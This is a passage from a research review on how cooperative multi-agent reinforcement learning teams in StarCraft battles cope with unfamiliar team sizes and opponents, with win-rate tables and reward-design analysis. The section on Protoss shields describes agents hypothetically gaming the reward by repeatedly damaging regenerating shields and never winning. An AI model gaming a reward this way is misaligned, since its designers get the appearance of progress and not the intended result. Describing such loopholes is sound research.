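In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) did this on five SMAX maps, including 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m. The team is outnumbered on all five, by the same margin in training and testing. The enemy follows a script with settings such as whether it shoots, which unit it attacks (the closest, the weakest or a random one) and where it moves. Combining these settings with three starting distances gives 189 different opponents.

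The researchers trained teams against some of these opponents and tested them against others. They compared several methods with their own, LEICA, which is MAPPO with a bonus reward for actions likely to influence what the enemy does next. The win rates below are averages over the five maps, with eight training runs per map.

| Training opponents | Held-out opponents | MAPPO, training opponents | MAPPO, held-out opponents | LEICA, training opponents | LEICA, held-out opponents |
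|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 | 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

With ten training opponents, MAPPO's win rate fell by 34 points although neither team gained or lost a unit. If the enemy had also had an extra Marine, it would have been easy to attribute the drop to the change in team size.

Some of this fall probably occurs because the held-out opponents are harder to beat. Of the ten training opponents, one never shoots and three others move at random, whereas all five held-out opponents shoot and none moves at random. Enemies that act at random are much easier to beat. When Kim and colleagues replaced enemy actions with random ones 40% of the time, MAPPO won 93% of its battles even against the held-out opponents.

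LEICA won 55.1% of battles against the held-out opponents without having trained against them, so MAPPO's transfer gap is at least 35 points. The exact gap is unknown because no reference policy was trained on those opponents. A version of MAPPO designed to infer the type of opponent from past observations won only 27%. Training against worst-case disturbances to the agents' actions did not help either, with a win rate of 1.8%.

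To separate the effect of an opponent's tactics from the effect of its team size, a study would need to test the same team against a familiar and an unfamiliar opponent, each with the usual number of units and with one more. Each opponent's policy would have to stay the same when it receives the extra unit. None of the studies discussed here includes all four combinations.

### Would self-play teach a team to defend?

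A team that has trained only in even battles might not have learned to retreat, stall or hold a defensive position when it is outnumbered. This is an inference, since no study here trained teams in even self-play and then added an enemy.

In self-play at 5 against 5, both sides start with the same strength, so walking up to the enemy and shooting is a reasonable plan. That plan usually loses against six opponents, but a team that never starts a battle at a disadvantage has less need to learn a better one.

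The rewards also favour fighting. In Leroy and colleagues' environment, rewards are never negative, and a team earns them only for damage, kills and wiping out the enemy. A losing team can therefore gain by trading shots, but not by just staying alive. The scoring uses a different rule, under which the side with more hit points left wins if time runs out. A team that is ahead could therefore win by running away, but it would never receive the reward for victory.

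StarCraft+ penalises both teams for a draw, which Li and colleagues say is meant to make them pursue victory instead of avoiding conflict. Standard SMAC counts running out of time as a defeat. Under either rule, five Marines that don't try to hold out against six may simply have learned what the rules reward.

On the other hand, self-play could make a team less dependent on equal numbers, because it produces uneven positions all the time. As soon as one Marine dies at 5 against 5, one copy of the policy is fighting 5 against 4 and the other 4 against 5, and the policy learns from both. A strong team that trains against a weak script is seldom behind, so it gets less practice at being outnumbered. Still, both sides have usually taken damage by the time these uneven positions arise, and the positions never include a sixth enemy.

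The closest evidence comes from a board game. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) includes a scenario that disadvantages the second player. During training, the program won every game against a random opponent when it played first, but never more than 35% of its games when it played second. The paper suggests that the second player rarely reaches a position from which it could push for a win, so it has trouble learning how to. Five Marines that keep losing to a learning team of six could have the same problem.

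But the program did learn to defend. Playing second against a script that rushes for the objective, it drew about 70% of its games when it could search ahead and 51% when it relied on its policy alone. A player that moved at random lost 96% of these games and drew the rest. The program had trained in the uneven scenario from the start, so its draws show that a disadvantaged side can learn to hold out, but not that it would do so after training only in even games.

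## What the reward pays for and how it shifts with the number of units

SMAC's default reward gives a team points for damage and kills even if it loses the battle. Each extra enemy adds to the points available for these, but the bonus for winning stays the same. A team might therefore learn to deal damage rather than win, or stop improving once it wins by a narrow margin. Either could hurt its performance when the number of units changes.

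### Five and six Marines in points

At each time step, a team earns one point for every hit point of damage it deals. Samvelyan and colleagues add 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, then scale everything so that a perfect battle earns about 20. The reward does not penalize the team for taking damage or losing units.

Suppose a Marine has 45 hit points. Killing one then earns 45 + 10 = 55 points, so the most a team can earn is

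5 × 55 + 200 = 475 against five Marines, and 6 × 55 + 200 = 530 against six.

Scaling multiplies these points by 20/475 in the first battle and by 20/530 in the second. The same calculation works for larger battles:

| Enemy Marines | Maximum before scaling | Scaled reward per kill | Scaled victory bonus | Scaled reward for killing all but one and losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 475 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
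| 6 | 530 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 11 | 805 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 30 | 1,850 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 17.2 |

Adding a sixth enemy lowers the victory bonus from 8.4 to 7.5. A team that kills five of the six but loses receives a reward of 10.4, more than half the maximum. On the map 27m_vs_30m, the victory bonus is only about a tenth of the total reward.

The scaling doesn't affect which plan is best in a given battle, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. A win is always worth as much as 3.6 kills, but the reward a team can collect without winning grows with the number of enemies. A victory bonus of 40 points per enemy would stay at 42% of the maximum for any number of Marines, but none of the studies discussed here tried this.

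In a zero-shot test, the policy has stopped learning, so the reward no longer affects it. The drop from 8.4 to 7.5 therefore can't cause a team to fail against a sixth enemy. The reward matters through the habits a team learned in earlier battles, or when training includes several team sizes or continues at the new size.

### What the reward may teach

An invented example shows how reward and win rate can conflict. Suppose five Marines are fighting six and can follow one of two plans. With the steady plan, they always kill five enemies and then lose, which earns a reward of 10.4. With the risky plan, they either win and earn 20, or collapse after two kills and earn 4.2. The risky plan has to win 39% of its battles to earn as much on average as the steady one. If it wins only a third of them, training will favour the steady plan even though that plan never wins.

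The conflict gets worse as the number of enemies grows. Against five enemies, where the steady plan kills four, the risky plan has to win only 30% of its battles. Against 11 enemies, where the steady plan kills ten, the risky plan has to win 63%.

Real plans rarely differ this much. A team that can kill five of six Marines is close to winning, so learning to deal more damage will often lead to victories too. Samvelyan and colleagues used the default reward in all their experiments, and QMIX reached a median win rate of 97% on 10m_vs_11m and 70% on 5m_vs_6m. It won more often on the larger map even though a losing team can get more reward there. The reward evidently doesn't prevent an outnumbered team from learning to win.

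The reward barely distinguishes narrow wins from easy ones, which may be a more important problem for transfer. A team that beats five enemies with one Marine left gets the same 20 points as a team that loses nobody. Losses do hurt a team indirectly, because a dead Marine can't deal any more damage. Samvelyan and colleagues also use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a bonus worth about 10% less if it arrives ten steps later, so quick wins are worth slightly more. But for a team that already wins every even battle, these are weak incentives to build the extra strength it would need against a sixth enemy.

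No study discussed here links SMAC's default reward to a failure at a new team size. To test for a link, researchers would have to train teams on the same battle with different rewards, then test all of them with an extra enemy.

### Damage that could pay more than once

In principle, a team could also earn reward without getting closer to victory. Stalkers and Zealots belong to the game's Protoss faction, whose units have shields on top of their health. These shields can grow back if a unit takes no new damage.

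This regeneration could open a loophole in the default reward. If damage to a regrown shield is rewarded like any other damage, a team can shoot the shield down, let it recover and shoot it down again. After 200 points of such damage, the team has received as much reward as the victory bonus would give. The supposed maximum of 20 would no longer apply, and because killing the enemy would end this source of reward, the policy with the highest reward might never win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) notes that reinforcement learning agents routinely find loopholes in their reward functions.

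Marines have no shields, so this can't explain a failure on 5m_vs_6m. But it shows how a team could keep earning reward for damage without getting any closer to winning. The map MMM2 may have a similar weakness, because a team can damage enemy units again after the enemy Medivac has healed them.

### Charging for a team's own losses

Researchers can change the reward in several ways. One is to reward the whole team instead of each agent separately. This is the only change for which a study discussed here compares both versions at team sizes that were not in training.

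The most direct change is to subtract points when a team takes damage or loses units. Suppose the penalty uses the same rates as the reward, so that losing a Marine subtracts 55 points. A team of five Marines that beats five enemies and keeps one Marine then earns 475 − 220 = 255 points before scaling, while a team that keeps four earns 420. Under the default reward, both earn 475. With the penalty, a team that already wins every even battle still has a reason to win by more, and learning to do so could help it against a sixth enemy.

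The same penalty can also encourage a team to avoid fighting. If five Marines kill three enemies and all die, they earn 165 points and lose 275, for a score of −110. If they could stay out of range until time ran out, they would score 0. If the penalty were halved, the lost battle would score about +28, and fighting would be better than staying away. The incentive to avoid fighting is strongest for a team that is likely to lose.

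*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related problem in a small hunting game. Two agents stand next to their prey, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team receives a reward r if both try and a penalty p if only one does, and either outcome ends the game.

Let q be the probability that the teammate tries. If an agent tries, its expected immediate reward is qr − (1 − q)p. If it moves away, the teammate may still try alone, so the expected reward is −qp. Leaving aside rewards later in the game, trying looks worse when

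qr − (1 − q)p < −qp, which simplifies to r < p(1/q − 2).

Early in training, agents choose at random, so q is 1/3 and the condition becomes r < p. If the penalty is larger than the reward, each agent learns to move away, even though catching the prey together is the best outcome. If the teammate tries more than half the time, no penalty, however large, causes this. According to Gupta and colleagues, agents trained with either VDN or QMIX can learn to move away in this situation.

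The penalty here is for acting alone rather than for losing units, but a firefight can also discourage acting alone. The first Marine to advance takes fire from the whole enemy team. If its teammates hang back, it learns from the penalty for damage to hang back too. The problem could grow with the team. If a catch needed two teammates instead of one, the chance of getting enough help at random would fall from 1/3 to 1/9.

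Gupta and colleagues address this by training agents on several versions of the task at once, each with different rewards and penalties. The agents learn the easier versions first and use what they have learned to explore the harder ones. This makes them try the joint catch more often, which raises q. The paper tests transfer to other reward functions, but not to other team sizes.

Another option is to introduce the penalty late. In *One Policy, Many Bodies*, Cao, An and colleagues (2026) train simulated figures with different builds to carry a table together. For the first 6,400 rounds of training, the team earns a reward for moving the table towards its destination and receives no penalty for moving it away. After that, it loses points for moving the table away. The delay gives the figures time to learn to grip, lift and carry without being penalised for unsteady movements. Cao and colleagues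 don't compare this with applying the penalty from the start, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

In StarCraft, Usunier and colleagues used a reward equal to the damage a team deals minus the damage it takes. They tested the resulting policies at new unit counts but trained none without the penalty for damage taken, so their results can't show whether that penalty helps or hurts transfer.

### Paying only for victory

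SMAC also has a setting that gives a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat, and nothing for damage or kills. This removes the conflict between the steady and the risky plan, since the better plan is the one that wins more often. It also stops regenerating shields from being a source of reward.

A reward based only on winning or losing gives an untrained team very little guidance. Samvelyan and colleagues' training program keeps the last 5,000 battles and learns from 32 of them at a time. If an untrained team won one battle in 1,000, the stored battles would include about five wins, and a batch of 32 would have only a 3% chance of containing at least one. In all the other batches, a team that killed five enemies would get the same −1 as a team that killed none. An extra enemy makes early wins even rarer, so the lack of guidance is worst in the uneven battles where the default reward distorts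 training most.

A reward for victory alone doesn't encourage wider margins, because winning with one survivor and winning with five both earn +1. If a team fails against an extra enemy because its margins are narrow, this reward won't fix the problem.

Experiments outside StarCraft show when rewarding only success can work. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) train teams made up of copies of one language model, a program that reads and writes text. The copies can message each other, and the team earns a reward only if at least one of them finds the right answer.

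In one task, each agent receives a private number, and the team has to list all the numbers in order. Teams of four learned this without demonstrations and reached a success rate of 93%. In the other task, the agents search a branching maze for an exit. Without demonstrations, they succeeded much less often, and training raised their success rate only modestly. After they had learned from demonstrations, further training improved them considerably. Rewarding success alone seems to work only if the team already succeeds sometimes.

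Jha and colleagues trained these teams with four agents and tested them with up to 16, but didn't train a comparison team with rewards for intermediate steps. Samvelyan and colleagues report results only with the default reward. Neither study shows whether rewarding only victory improves transfer.

### Dividing by the number of units present

More units can deal more damage, so rewards for damage tend to be largest at the start of a battle and shrink as units die. Usunier and colleagues warn that this would bias learning towards the early part of the battle. To correct this, they divide the reward a team can still earn by the number of units on the field.

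Let r_{t+1} be the reward that follows step t, and let R_t be the total reward from step t to the end of the battle. Then

R_t = r_{t+1} + R_{t+1}

Now let z_t be the number of living units on both sides, and define the normalised total as n_t = R_t / z_t. Since R_{t+1} is equal to z_{t+1} × n_{t+1}, it follows that

n_t = (r_{t+1} + z_{t+1} n_{t+1}) / z_t

For example, a battle might have two steps left, with two Marines facing two enemies, so four units are alive. In the first step, the team deals 12 damage and takes 6, for a reward of 6, and one enemy dies, leaving three units. In the final step, the team deals another 12 damage, takes none and kills the last enemy.

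The calculation works backwards from the final step. No reward follows that step, so its normalised total is (12 + 0) / 3 = 4. The normalised total for the step before is (6 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 4.5. Adding the rewards directly gives the same result, (6 + 12) / 4 = 4.5.

The formula can also be written as n_t = r_{t+1} / z_t + (z_{t+1} / z_t) n_{t+1}, where the ratio z_{t+1} / z_t works like a discount factor. The ratio is 1 when no unit dies and 3/4 when one of four units dies.

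The division also keeps rewards similar across battle sizes. Marines in Brood War have 40 hit points each, so a team that kills every enemy without taking damage earns 200 points at 5 against 5, 640 at 15 against 16 and 800 at 18 against 20. Divided by the starting number of units on both teams, these totals become 20.0, 20.6 and 21.1. A network trained on several of these battles would not have to learn a different reward scale for each one.

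However, the division doesn't change which command is best at a given moment, because it divides every command's value by the same number. It can make learning easier, but it adds no incentive to learn tactics that work at other team sizes. The policies trained with it transferred unevenly. The zero-order Marine policy won only 17% of its battles at 18 against 20. Usunier and colleagues' comparison of training methods doesn't include a version without the division, so the division's effect on transfer is unknown.

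### Normalising each team size separately

When training mixes several team sizes, one size can dominate the learning even if every size appears equally often. Many training algorithms adjust a policy according to the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better or worse the action did than expected. If advantages are typically larger for one team size, that size has more influence on the shared policy.

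Cao and colleagues train teams of two, three and four, and choose the size at random for each attempt. Teams receive several parts of the reward only while every member has both hands on the table. If each member independently kept both hands on the table 95% of the time, a team of two would meet this condition 90% of the time and a team of four 81%, so equally skilled teams of different sizes would receive different rewards.

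To keep this from affecting the strength of the updates, Cao and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each team size. Normalising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the values' spread. As an invented example, suppose the advantages are +10 and −10 in teams of two, and +2 and −2 in teams of four. Normalising them all together gives about ±1.4 for the small teams and ±0.3 for the large ones, so the small teams still have five times as much influence. Normalising each size separately gives ±1 for both.

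One part of the reward also depends on the team size. It is higher when a team of k figures is spaced around the table at angles close to 360/k degrees. Training on several team sizes therefore encourages a policy to adjust its formation, whereas a policy trained only with five robots, like the ones Agarwal and colleagues tested, only needs to form a pentagon.

Cao and colleagues then tested their policy on larger teams without further training:

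| Team size | In training? | Successful carries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 96.7% |
| 4 | Yes | 94.5% |
| 8 | No | 87.8% |
| 12 | No | 80.0% |
| 16 | No | 51.0% |

The policy transfers well to eight figures and much less well to 16. No policies trained at the larger sizes are available for comparison, so part of the decline may come from the greater difficulty of coordinating a large team. The method also differs from its competitors in many other ways, including its network and the information the figures have about each other's bodies. Cao and colleagues' ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, do not isolate the effect of the separate normalisation or the adjustable spacing.

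SMAC already scales rewards so that a perfect battle of any size gives a total reward of about 20, but this doesn't fully equalise the advantages. A kill is worth 2.3 against five Marines and 2.1 against six, and the spread of results can also differ between the two battles.

### Setting costs as a share of the team's allowance

A penalty with a fixed price also changes in importance as a team grows. Jha and colleagues want their language-model teams to succeed without wasting text, so they charge for each token, a word or piece of a word that a model generates. Every agent can generate at most L tokens, which gives a team of N agents an allowance of NL. A team that fails earns 0. A team that succeeds earns

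1 − 0.25 × (tokens used / NL)

In the maze task, L is 8,192. A team of four that uses half its allowance, or 16,384 tokens, receives a reward of 0.875. A team of eight that uses half its allowance generates twice as many tokens and receives the same reward. If the penalty per token were fixed at the level for four agents, the team of eight would receive only 0.75 for the same number of tokens per member.

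Jha and colleagues penalize token use only when the team succeeds, because penalizing it in failed attempts would reward a failing team for giving up early. The same problem occurs when Marines avoid a fight to save hit points. Since the penalty never exceeds 0.25, any success also gets a higher reward than any failure.

The teams kept some of their skill when they had more agents than in training, but this isn't evidence for the proportional penalty. All the teams trained with four agents, so NL never changed, and the penalty was the same as a fixed one per token. The two would differ only if training included several team sizes or continued at a new one.

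The same idea could be adapted to SMAC by cutting a winning team's bonus by up to a quarter, in proportion to the share of its hit points it has lost. A team of five Marines would receive 80% of the bonus if it won with one unhurt survivor and 95% if it won with four. This would encourage wider margins without giving a losing team a reason to run away. None of the studies discussed here tested it.

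### From individual to team reward

When a whole team shares one reward, it is hard to determine how much each agent's actions contributed. If all members contribute equally, an agent accounts for 20% of the reward in a team of five and 17% in a team of six. Rewarding each Marine for the damage it deals would give it a clearer signal but discourage useful sacrifices, such as drawing fire so that teammates can shoot.

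A reward schedule can combine the two by paying agent i

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

and raising τ from 0 to 1 during training. The agents would first learn basic skills from their own results and later learn to cooperate. None of the studies discussed here tests this gradual change at a new team size.

The closest evidence comes from Jha and colleagues, who compared the two extremes. They trained some language-model teams with a shared reward and others in which each agent was rewarded only for its own success. In the task of listing everyone's numbers, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward and 13% of the time with individual rewards.

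Under individual rewards, an agent gains nothing by sending its own number, because only its teammates can use it. The agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually stopped sending their own. With a shared reward, most teams settled on having every agent send its number once to everyone.

This routine also worked in larger teams without further training, and the shared-reward teams kept a clear advantage with up to 12 agents, three times as many as in training. With 16, both versions struggled. Part of that decline comes from the task, because each agent has to receive more numbers in a larger team. If each number reaches a given teammate 95% of the time, that teammate has the full list 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of 16. Measuring the transfer gap would require a reference team trained with 16 agents.

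In the maze task, the choice of reward made no significant difference with four agents. Any agent can reach the exit alone, and reports from teammates help it get there, so agents have little reason to withhold information. A shared reward seems to matter most when an agent's action mainly benefits others. The evidence is limited because Jha and colleagues trained each version only once and used small models.

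Their results also suggest a risk in schedules that start with individual rewards and later switch to a team reward. In the number task, agents would learn to keep their numbers to themselves and would have to unlearn this after the switch. Marines might first learn to save themselves, then have to learn to take fire for the team.

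## Training on a few Marine battles and testing on the rest

Training a team on several battles of different sizes is another way to prepare it for unfamiliar numbers. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Marine-Hard, a set of twelve SMAC battles between Marines. The policies learned from recordings of three battles and then played the other nine without further training. Some coped well with new numbers, but one that simply imitated the recordings won 95% of its battles with 9 Marines against 10 and at most 16% with 8 against 9.

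### Three training battles and nine tests

The training battles are 3 against 3, 5 against 6 and 9 against 10. The table compares each test battle with the closest training battle. The last column shows how effective the team's Marines must be, relative to the enemy's, for an even match under Lanchester's square law.

| Test battle | Closest training battle | Change | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
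| 4 against 4 | 3 against 3 | one more on each side | 1.00 |
| 5 against 5 | 5 against 6 | one enemy fewer | 1.00 |
| 10 against 10 | 9 against 10 | one teammate more | 1.00 |
| 12 against 12 | 9 against 10 | three teammates and two enemies more | 1.00 |
| 7 against 8 | 5 against 6 or 9 against 10 | two more or two fewer on each side | 1.31 |
| 8 against 9 | 9 against 10 | one fewer on each side | 1.27 |
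| 10 against 11 | 9 against 10 | one more on each side | 1.21 |
| 10 against 12 | 9 against 10 | one teammate and two enemies more | 1.44 |
| 13 against 15 | 9 against 10 | four teammates and five enemies more | 1.33 |

In Marine-Hard, only the 5 against 5 and 10 against 10 tests differ from a training battle by a single unit, and both are easier than that training battle. No test adds one Marine to the enemy alone or removes one from the team alone.

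The recordings come in four sets of different quality. The "expert" set contains 2,000 battles per map, played by a QMIX team after 2 million training steps. The "medium" set contains battles played by a team with about half the expert's win rate. The "medium-expert" set mixes the two, and the "medium-replay" set contains the battles that the medium team played while it was learning.

### Skills for every battle and skills for one

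Liu, Shu and colleagues propose HiSSD, a method that uses an entity-based network. It calculates two lists of numbers, which they call skills, from each agent's observations.

The common skills should capture what all battles share. During training, a second network has to predict the next state of the whole battle from the common skills of all agents, so the skills must contain information about how a battle develops. Moments that turn out better than expected count for more. Their weight is

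exp((r + γV(next) − V(now)) / α)

where r is the reward, V is an estimate of the reward still to come, and α is 10. A moment that turns out one point better than expected therefore counts about 11% more than one that goes as expected.

The task-specific skills are meant to differ between types of battle, so training pulls two agents' lists together if the agents are in the same type of battle and pushes them apart otherwise. A final network combines an agent's observation with both lists and learns to copy the recorded action. In the tests, each agent uses only its own observations.

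With expert recordings, HiSSD won 61% of battles on average over the nine tests. A version without common skills won 46%, about the same as plain imitation. On the three training maps, removing the common skills lowered the win rate by only 4 points, so they evidently matter most for transfer. When training no longer pushed different battles apart, the average on the test maps fell to 53%.

### Win rates by battle, method and quality of recording

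The table shows win rates in percent after training on expert recordings, with the spread over five training runs. "Imitation" is the better of two methods that copy recorded actions. UPDeT-m is the attention-based UPDeT adapted to learn from recordings. ODIS is an earlier method that learns only common skills.

| Battle | HiSSD | ODIS | UPDeT-m | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 (training) | 99.5 ± 0.3 | 98.4 ± 2.7 | 82.8 ± 16.0 | 97.7 ± 2.6 |
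| 5 against 6 (training) | 66.1 ± 7.0 | 53.9 ± 5.1 | 17.2 ± 28.0 | 50.4 ± 2.3 |
| 9 against 10 (training) | 95.5 ± 2.7 | 80.4 ± 8.7 | 3.1 ± 5.4 | 95.3 ± 1.6 |
| 4 against 4 | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 95.3 ± 3.5 | 33.0 ± 27.1 | 92.1 ± 3.5 |
| 5 against 5 | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 89.1 ± 10.0 | 33.6 ± 40.2 | 87.1 ± 10.5 |
| 10 against 10 | 98.4 ± 0.8 | 93.8 ± 2.2 | 54.7 ± 44.4 | 90.5 ± 3.8 |
| 12 against 12 | 75.5 ± 19.7 | 58.6 ± 11.8 | 17.2 ± 28.0 | 70.8 ± 15.2 |
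| 7 against 8 | 35.3 ± 9.8 | 25.0 ± 15.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 18.8 ± 3.1 |
| 8 against 9 | 47.0 ± 6.2 | 19.6 ± 6.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.8 ± 3.3 |
| 10 against 11 | 86.3 ± 14.6 | 42.4 ± 7.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 45.3 ± 11.1 |
| 10 against 12 | 14.5 ± 9.1 | 1.6 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 1.5 |
| 13 against 15 | 1.3 ± 2.5 | 2.3 ± 2.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Liu, Shu and colleagues report the best score for each battle, which probably makes all the figures a little optimistic. With weaker recordings, HiSSD achieved these win rates:

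| Test battle | Medium | Medium-expert | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 77.3 ± 10.2 | 91.1 ± 6.1 | 77.3 ± 1.9 |
| 5 against 5 | 88.4 ± 8.4 | 98.3 ± 1.8 | 88.1 ± 13.4 |
| 10 against 10 | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 96.4 ± 2.1 | 94.7 ± 2.6 |
| 12 against 12 | 86.4 ± 6.0 | 88.4 ± 11.8 | 90.3 ± 3.6 |
| 7 against 8 | 14.2 ± 10.1 | 30.5 ± 10.4 | 21.7 ± 4.7 |
| 8 against 9 | 15.3 ± 2.8 | 35.2 ± 18.3 | 14.5 ± 4.0 |
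| 10 against 11 | 43.6 ± 4.6 | 54.7 ± 6.8 | 42.5 ± 4.4 |
| 10 against 12 | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 1.0 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| 13 against 15 | 1.4 ± 2.4 | 5.2 ± 3.7 | 3.6 ± 2.1 |

HiSSD's lead is less consistent here. With medium-quality recordings, ODIS won 28% of battles with 7 Marines against 8, twice HiSSD's rate, although ODIS's results varied by 22 points between runs. Weaker recordings hurt HiSSD much more in uneven battles than in large even ones.

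The results for the two single-unit changes can be compared with direct training, because Liu, Shu and colleagues also trained HiSSD on a second set of maps that includes 5 against 5 and 10 against 10. With expert recordings, there was practically no transfer gap. The policies trained on those battles won 99.9% and 95.2%, and the transferred policies won 99.2% and 98.4%. With medium recordings, the transferred policies did better at 10 against 10, winning 98% compared with 85%. The medium team recorded at 9 against 10 won 41% of its battles while outnumbered, so it was probably a better model to copy than the team recorded at 10 against 10, which won 54% with even numbers.

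### Why 8 against 9 is harder than 10 against 11

Distance from the team sizes used in training can't explain HiSSD's win rates. It won 47% of battles at 8 against 9 and 86% at 10 against 11, though both differ from the training battle of 9 against 10 by one Marine per side. It won only 35% at 7 against 8, which lies between two training battles.

The advantage a team needs explains more of the results. When the enemy has one extra Marine, HiSSD's win rate falls as the required advantage rises from 1.21 (10 against 11) to 1.27 (8 against 9) and 1.31 (7 against 8). By the square law, a team that wins about half its battles at 8 against 9 has Marines roughly 1.27 times as effective as the enemy's. That is enough to win most battles at 10 against 11, but not at 7 against 8 or 10 against 12.

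However, the same policy won 66% at 5 against 6, where it needs an advantage of 1.44. It had learned to control five Marines well enough to overcome that disadvantage, but this skill did not carry over to seven. Distance from the training battles seems to matter too. At 13 against 15 the team needs a smaller advantage than at 10 against 12, yet it almost never won. The fall at 12 against 12 is consistent with this, but it is less certain because HiSSD's average there ranged from 59% to 88% when Liu, Shu and colleagues varied two of its settings.

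The dips at 7 against 8 and 8 against 9 are more stable. Across the same variations, HiSSD never won more than 35% of battles at 7 against 8 or 59% at 8 against 9, but it always won at least 93% at 9 against 10. Plain imitation and ODIS, which don't use task-specific skills, show similar dips, so misidentifying the battle can't be the only cause.

The battles themselves are also winnable. In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two methods on recordings that included 8 against 9, and both won about 87% of those battles. Measured against that 87%, the transfer gap is about 40 points for HiSSD and about 71 for imitation. The recordings came from different expert teams, so these gaps are approximate, but they are too large to dismiss.

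### Eleven training maps and sixty tests

MaskMA learns from expert recordings of 11 standard SMAC maps. At every time step during training, it hides a random share of the units from the network, anywhere from none to all. This prepares the agents for battles in which they see only nearby units. The network also scores each attack using the features of both the attacker and the target.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on 60 other maps. It won 78% of these battles on average, compared with 44% for MADT, an earlier method that uses one long list of actions and blocks those that a battle doesn't need. MADT is a useful test of the padding approach, because it can run with more enemies but has no shared rule for attacking them. The averages hide large differences:

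| Battle | In training? | MADT | MaskMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | Yes | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | Yes | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| 4 Marines against 4 | No | 28.9% | 100% |
| 5 Marines against 5 | No | 98.4% | 100% |
| 6 Marines against 6 | No | 47.7% | 99.2% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | No | 0% | 78.9% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | Yes | 15.6% | 99.2% |
| 2 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | No | 0.8% | 7.0% |
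| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | No | 0% | 8.6% |

MADT matched MaskMA on the Marine maps used for training, but it lost every battle in which 10 Marines faced 11, while MaskMA won 79%. QMIX teams that Samvelyan and colleagues trained on that map won 97%, which suggests a transfer gap of about 18 percentage points for MaskMA.

The mixed armies give one of the clearest examples of brittleness. Removing one Stalker from each side cut MaskMA's win rate from 99% to 7%. The sides stayed equal, so being outnumbered can't explain the fall. HiSSD won 80% of its battles with 2 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side after training on three other mixtures of the same units, so a high win rate was possible. The two studies' maps may have different starting positions, but that seems unlikely to explain the 73-point gap between HiSSD and MaskMA.

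A possible reason is that every MaskMA training map with Stalkers gave the team exactly three of them, whereas HiSSD trained with both two and three. But MaskMA didn't always fail with two Stalkers. It won 99% of battles with 2 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against nine Marines and a Medivac. ODIS trained on the same mixtures as HiSSD, yet its win rate also fell, from 88% to 27%, when each side had one fewer Stalker. Training on several team sizes helps only if the method learns a rule that fits the sizes in between.

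### A Marine that freezes and a Marine that joins

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also changed the size of MaskMA's team during battles. In one test, eight Marines fought nine enemies, and one of the Marines froze partway through. In the other, seven Marines started against nine enemies and an eighth joined them later.

| When the change happens | One Marine freezes at 8 against 9 | One Marine joins at 7 against 9 |
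|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.7% | 0% |
| After one fifth of the battle | 1.6% | 80.5% |
| After two fifths | 37.5% | 78.1% |
| After three fifths | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| After four fifths | 86.7% | 10.9% |

The paper describes the results with a frozen Marine as robust, but the team lost almost every battle when the Marine broke down early. These losses don't prove that the policy reacted badly, because seven Marines need an advantage of 1.65 against nine, and MaskMA won none of the battles that started 7 against 9. Without a reference policy for that matchup, nobody can tell how much better the team could have done.

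The table does show how poorly the theory of Mahajan and colleagues fits a firefight. They describe a team by the weighted average of its members' capabilities, C = w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ. If agent j leaves and the other weights grow in proportion, the new average C′ satisfies

C′ − C = wⱼ(C′ − cⱼ)

The limit on the loss is proportional to this difference, which is zero for identical Marines. In MaskMA's battles, a single identical Marine changed the win rate by up to 85 percentage points. The theorem concerns the best attainable value, and MaskMA's policy isn't optimal, so the results don't strictly refute it.

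A Stalker among Zealots has different capabilities from its teammates, so the limit is above zero. The limit shrinks in larger teams, where each agent has less weight. But it applies to optimal policies, and little can be inferred from it about policies that learned from a few thousand recordings. HiSSD's dip at 7 against 8 is a failure of learning, which these theorems don't cover.

### Training on every size from three to seven

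*CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of three to seven units and tested them with two and eight. A central controller receives every agent's observations and assigns each agent a role. Besides the usual reward, the controller receives a bonus when an agent's role depends on information about its teammates and another when the agents' roles differ. The controller needs a view of the whole team during the battle, which standard SMAC agents don't have.

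The comparison methods include AQMIX, which is QMIX with attention, and REFIL, which adds the random groups of units that Iqbal and colleagues proposed. In COPA, a coach sends strategies to the agents. ALMA normally divides agents among subtasks, but here it had only one subtask. The mixed armies contain either Stalkers and Zealots, or Marines, Marauders and Medivacs.

| Method | 2 Marines | 8 Marines | 8 Stalkers and Zealots | 8 Marines, Marauders and Medivacs |
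|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQMIX | 48.1% | 48.5% | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| REFIL | 56.4% | 65.6% | 43.4% | 59.6% |
| COPA | 57.0% | 48.8% | 37.0% | 61.2% |
| ALMA | 80.9% | 79.1% | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| CORD | 59.3% | 65.5% | 49.1% | 71.3% |

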